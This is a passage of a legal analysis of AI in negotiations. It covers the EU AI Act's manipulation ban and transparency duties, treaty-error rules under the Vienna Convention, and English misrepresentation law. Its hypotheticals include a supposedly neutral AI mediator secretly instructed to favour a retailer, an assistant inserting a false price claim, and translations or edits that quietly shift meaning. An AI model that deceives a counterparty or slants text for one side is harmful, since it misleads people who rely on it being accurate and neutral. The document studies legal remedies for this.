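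UMass Amherst (2026) announced new guidance for judges, mediators and arbitrators that builds on standards the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025. The UNCITRAL slides list two options for future rules: mandatory disclosure, and independent accuracy tests with results shown on something like a food label. A label for mediators would also need a score for bias.

Searches found no comparable code from a diplomatic body. Delegations that want such rules will have to agree on them at the start of the talks, as they already do for interpreters and minutes.

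### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on the subject. It also binds providers outside the Union if people use their system's output inside it. Article 5 has banned several practices since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these bans but do not bind the courts.

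Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* divides the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. For example, suppose the retailer that settles disputes with its suppliers through an AI mediator it calls neutral has secretly told the mediator to propose whichever acceptable package suits the retailer best.

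The ban applies only if someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, which is easy to show. Because the ban covers users as well as providers, the retailer cannot simply blame the software company.

To be prohibited, the system must also use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. Subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice, and manipulative ones exploit things like cognitive biases. The retailer's mediator uses neither, but presenting it as neutral is plausibly deceptive. If it were not presented as neutral, the suppliers' case would be much weaker, because *Recital 29* in the Act's preamble protects common and legitimate commercial practices.

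The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Lawful persuasion does not meet this test. A supplier could argue that he accepted a package because he thought a neutral mediator had found nothing better. Rerunning the same disputes with neutral instructions would help show what he might have been offered.

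The hardest condition to meet is significant harm. Financial loss counts, and under the Commission's guidelines its significance depends on its severity, scale and cumulative effects, how vulnerable the victims are and whether the loss is reversible. A €200 loss on one order would hardly qualify, but the same loss for each of 5,000 small suppliers totals €1 million and might. It is also unclear whether a company counts as a "person" who can suffer harm, so a sole trader like the baker may be in a better position than a large supplier.

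The ban does not require an intention to manipulate. However, the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the guidelines make an exception if the effect was incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. They also exempt a system that invents misleading information if its provider has warned users that this can happen. A system that favours one side by accident would therefore probably fall outside the ban, while one secretly instructed to do so might not.

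A successful case can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, but it would not compensate the suppliers, who would have to sue under national law to get their money back.

The Act's national security exclusion also exempts some government systems from these bans, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. It covers systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. A tool that a defence ministry built for arms-control talks would fall outside the Act, but an assistant that a trade ministry uses for tariff talks probably would not.

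### What the other side has a right to know

Article 50 of the Act contains transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain two that matter in negotiations. A system that deals directly with people has to make clear that it is an AI, and systems that generate text have to mark it in a way that software can detect. Both duties fall on the provider. On the Commission's reading, they apply as follows:

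| Use of AI | Must the other party learn that it is dealing with AI? | Must the text carry a machine-readable mark? |
|---|---|---|
| A delegate or mediator writes directly to a person | Yes | Yes |
| A model rewrites a letter, and a person reviews and sends it | No | Yes, if the rewrite changes style, structure and meaning |
| A model corrects the grammar | No | No, if the meaning stays the same |
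| A model translates the letter | No | No |
| A model summarises the letter for its recipient | No | Yes |

Neither duty therefore applies to translation, although translations are the outputs that the parties are least able to check themselves. The exemption for grammar correction is based on the assumption that such edits are harmless, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. Since the exemption does not cover changes that affect "meaning, style or intent", the output of some ordinary proofreading tools may need a mark.

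A mark shows that an AI produced or changed the text, but not which words changed or whom the change helped. The Commission does not require providers to keep a history of modifications. A buyer who finds the mark on a supplier's letter would learn more from the supplier's own draft.

The Commission's rule for AI agents could be more useful. Under it, an agent that negotiates or concludes contracts with people should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The retailer's mediator arguably breaks this rule by posing as neutral, and a supplier could say so without proving that anyone suffered significant harm. But the article itself mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, so a court might reject the Commission's addition.

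Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not the general start date of Article 50, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported in a June briefing, before the amendments took effect, that systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

The postponed duties could matter more to negotiators than the marks do. The UNCITRAL slides describe dispute resolution as potentially high-risk where the proceedings have legal effects. Developers of high-risk systems have to test them rigorously for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. If these duties cover AI mediators, a supplier could ask whether the developer had tested for bias, instead of having to find it himself.

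### Does biased editing escape the law?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the biases they found in edited posts are legal in Europe. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for bias in one direction. Developers of the largest models must also assess "systemic risks", such as the large-scale spread of illegal or discriminatory content, but a slightly slanted edit is unlikely to qualify. AI systems that influence elections count as high-risk only if that is their intended purpose.

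The Digital Services Act, a separate European law, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to look for harm to public debate and fundamental rights. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased editing could cause such harm but concede that nobody has shown that it does. They also doubt that authorities would enforce either law against large American companies.

Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss Article 5(1)(a) in their legal analysis, but an opposing argument would start there. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an unintended effect can be enough for the ban to apply, and the Commission considers that the ban on subliminal techniques covers influence on people's opinions as well as their decisions. Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, although it entered into force in August 2024 and the bans already apply.

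Their conclusion still seems right for the small average shifts they measured, because it would be very hard to show that one edited post caused anyone significant harm. But it is too sweeping to apply to a mediator with secret instructions. Private negotiations have even less protection than social media in one respect, because the duties on very large platforms do not cover two companies that exchange offers by email.

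### Treaties

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rules for a state that discovers a problem in a treaty it has signed. Suppose two states negotiate a fishing treaty using AI translation. Under the English text, each state "should" limit its catch, but under the French text, each state must do so.

Under Article 33, both texts have equal authority if the parties adopted both as authentic, unless they agreed that one prevails. The law presumes that the terms mean the same in each. If the ordinary methods of interpretation do not resolve a difference, the reader has to adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's purpose. In this case, that meaning might well be a binding limit, which the English-speaking government never meant to accept. A translation that the parties have not made authentic has no such authority, so they can use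 AI translations freely as working papers, as long as people check every version that will bind them.

Differences between the language versions of an agreement have had grave consequences before. The Amharic text of the 1889 Treaty of Wuchale allowed Ethiopia's emperor to conduct his foreign relations through Italy, while the Italian text required him to. Italy used its version to claim a protectorate over Ethiopia, and the two countries were at war by 1895.

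Article 79 lets states correct an error in the text, including a mismatch between languages. It works well for errors that every state wants fixed, because the corrected text normally applies from the start. But the states have to agree that there is an error. If a treaty has a depositary, an official or government that looks after the text, the depositary can propose the correction and set a deadline for objections, but a state that benefits from the mistake can object.

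Under Article 48, a state can invoke an error to escape a treaty altogether, but only if the error concerns a fact or situation that formed an essential basis of its consent, not just the treaty's wording. A state might be able to do so if an AI adviser wrongly reported that fish stocks had doubled. It cannot invoke the error if its own conduct contributed to it or if the circumstances should have alerted it. A ministry that relied on a chatbot's figure without checking it would have difficulty on both points.

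The International Court of Justice applied a similar rule in 1962, in a dispute between Cambodia and Thailand over the temple of Preah Vihear. In the early 1900s, Siam (now Thailand) lacked the technical means to map the border, so it asked French officers to do it, although France ruled Cambodia and was the other party. Their map put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the map was wrong, but the court rejected the plea of error because Siamese officials had seen the map and accepted it for decades. A state that lets its counterpart's software draft an annex, and then accepts the result, could likewise find it hard to plead error later.

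Article 49, on fraud, requires "the fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State". It therefore does not apply if a software company slanted its translations on its own, whether for profit or to please a government that was not part of the talks, even if the deception was deliberate. The injured state would have to show that the other party directed the company or knowingly used a bias in the translations to deceive. That would take intelligence reports or leaked messages. States have hardly ever invoked this article, so there is little precedent to rely on.

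### Contracts

Contract law varies between countries. English law, which many international contracts adopt, gives an idea of what a party would have to prove.

A claimant alleging misrepresentation must show that the other party, or someone acting for it, made a false statement of fact that helped persuade her to sign. She can then ask a court to undo the contract or award damages. To prove fraud, she must show that the other party knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, she can often recover damages without proving fraud, unless the other party shows that it had reasonable grounds to believe what it said.

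If the café owner's assistant adds a false claim that similar ovens sell for €7,000 and he sends the letter, the statement is his. The fact that his assistant wrote it is unlikely to count as reasonable grounds. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about fares that its website chatbot had given a passenger, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

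The dropped Friday deadline is different, because the baker's email was accurate and the café owner's own software created the false impression. He has no claim against her, and a court would normally hold him to the email he accepted. He might complain to the software company, but the terms of such products commonly limit its liability.

A one-sided package from the retailer's mediator contains no false statement, and keeping quiet about a better option is generally not misrepresentation. The supplier's best argument is again that the retailer called the mediator neutral. If the retailer said this while instructing the mediator not to be, it made a false statement of fact. The supplier would be better protected if the retailer promised neutrality in the contract, because he could then claim for breach without having to show that the statement persuaded him to sign.

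Mistake is a narrower remedy. When both parties share a false belief, the contract fails only if the mistake makes performance impossible or essentially different from what they agreed. When only one party is mistaken about the terms, it usually has to show that the other knew, or must have known. In a 1939 case, a seller meant to offer hare skins at a price per piece but quoted the same figure per pound, which brought the price down to about a third of what the trade would have expected. The court held that the buyer must have noticed the mistake, so he could not enforce the deal.

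A party's knowledge is harder to establish when software made the deal. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had concluded at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake, and held that the trading platform had no right to cancel the trades. A language model generates its offers during the negotiation, so its owner may never have thought about the price.

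If a document does not record what the parties agreed, a court can correct it, a remedy called rectification. Unlike correction under Article 79, rectification does not need the other side's consent, but it does need convincing evidence of what both sides intended. The parties' original messages could provide that evidence, while AI-written minutes might repeat the error.

A claim about a biased intermediary also depends on records that the other party or the provider often holds. Before negotiations start, the parties can require the platform's operator to keep a full log. The usual time limit for a contract claim in England is six years, so the operator should keep the log for at least that long.
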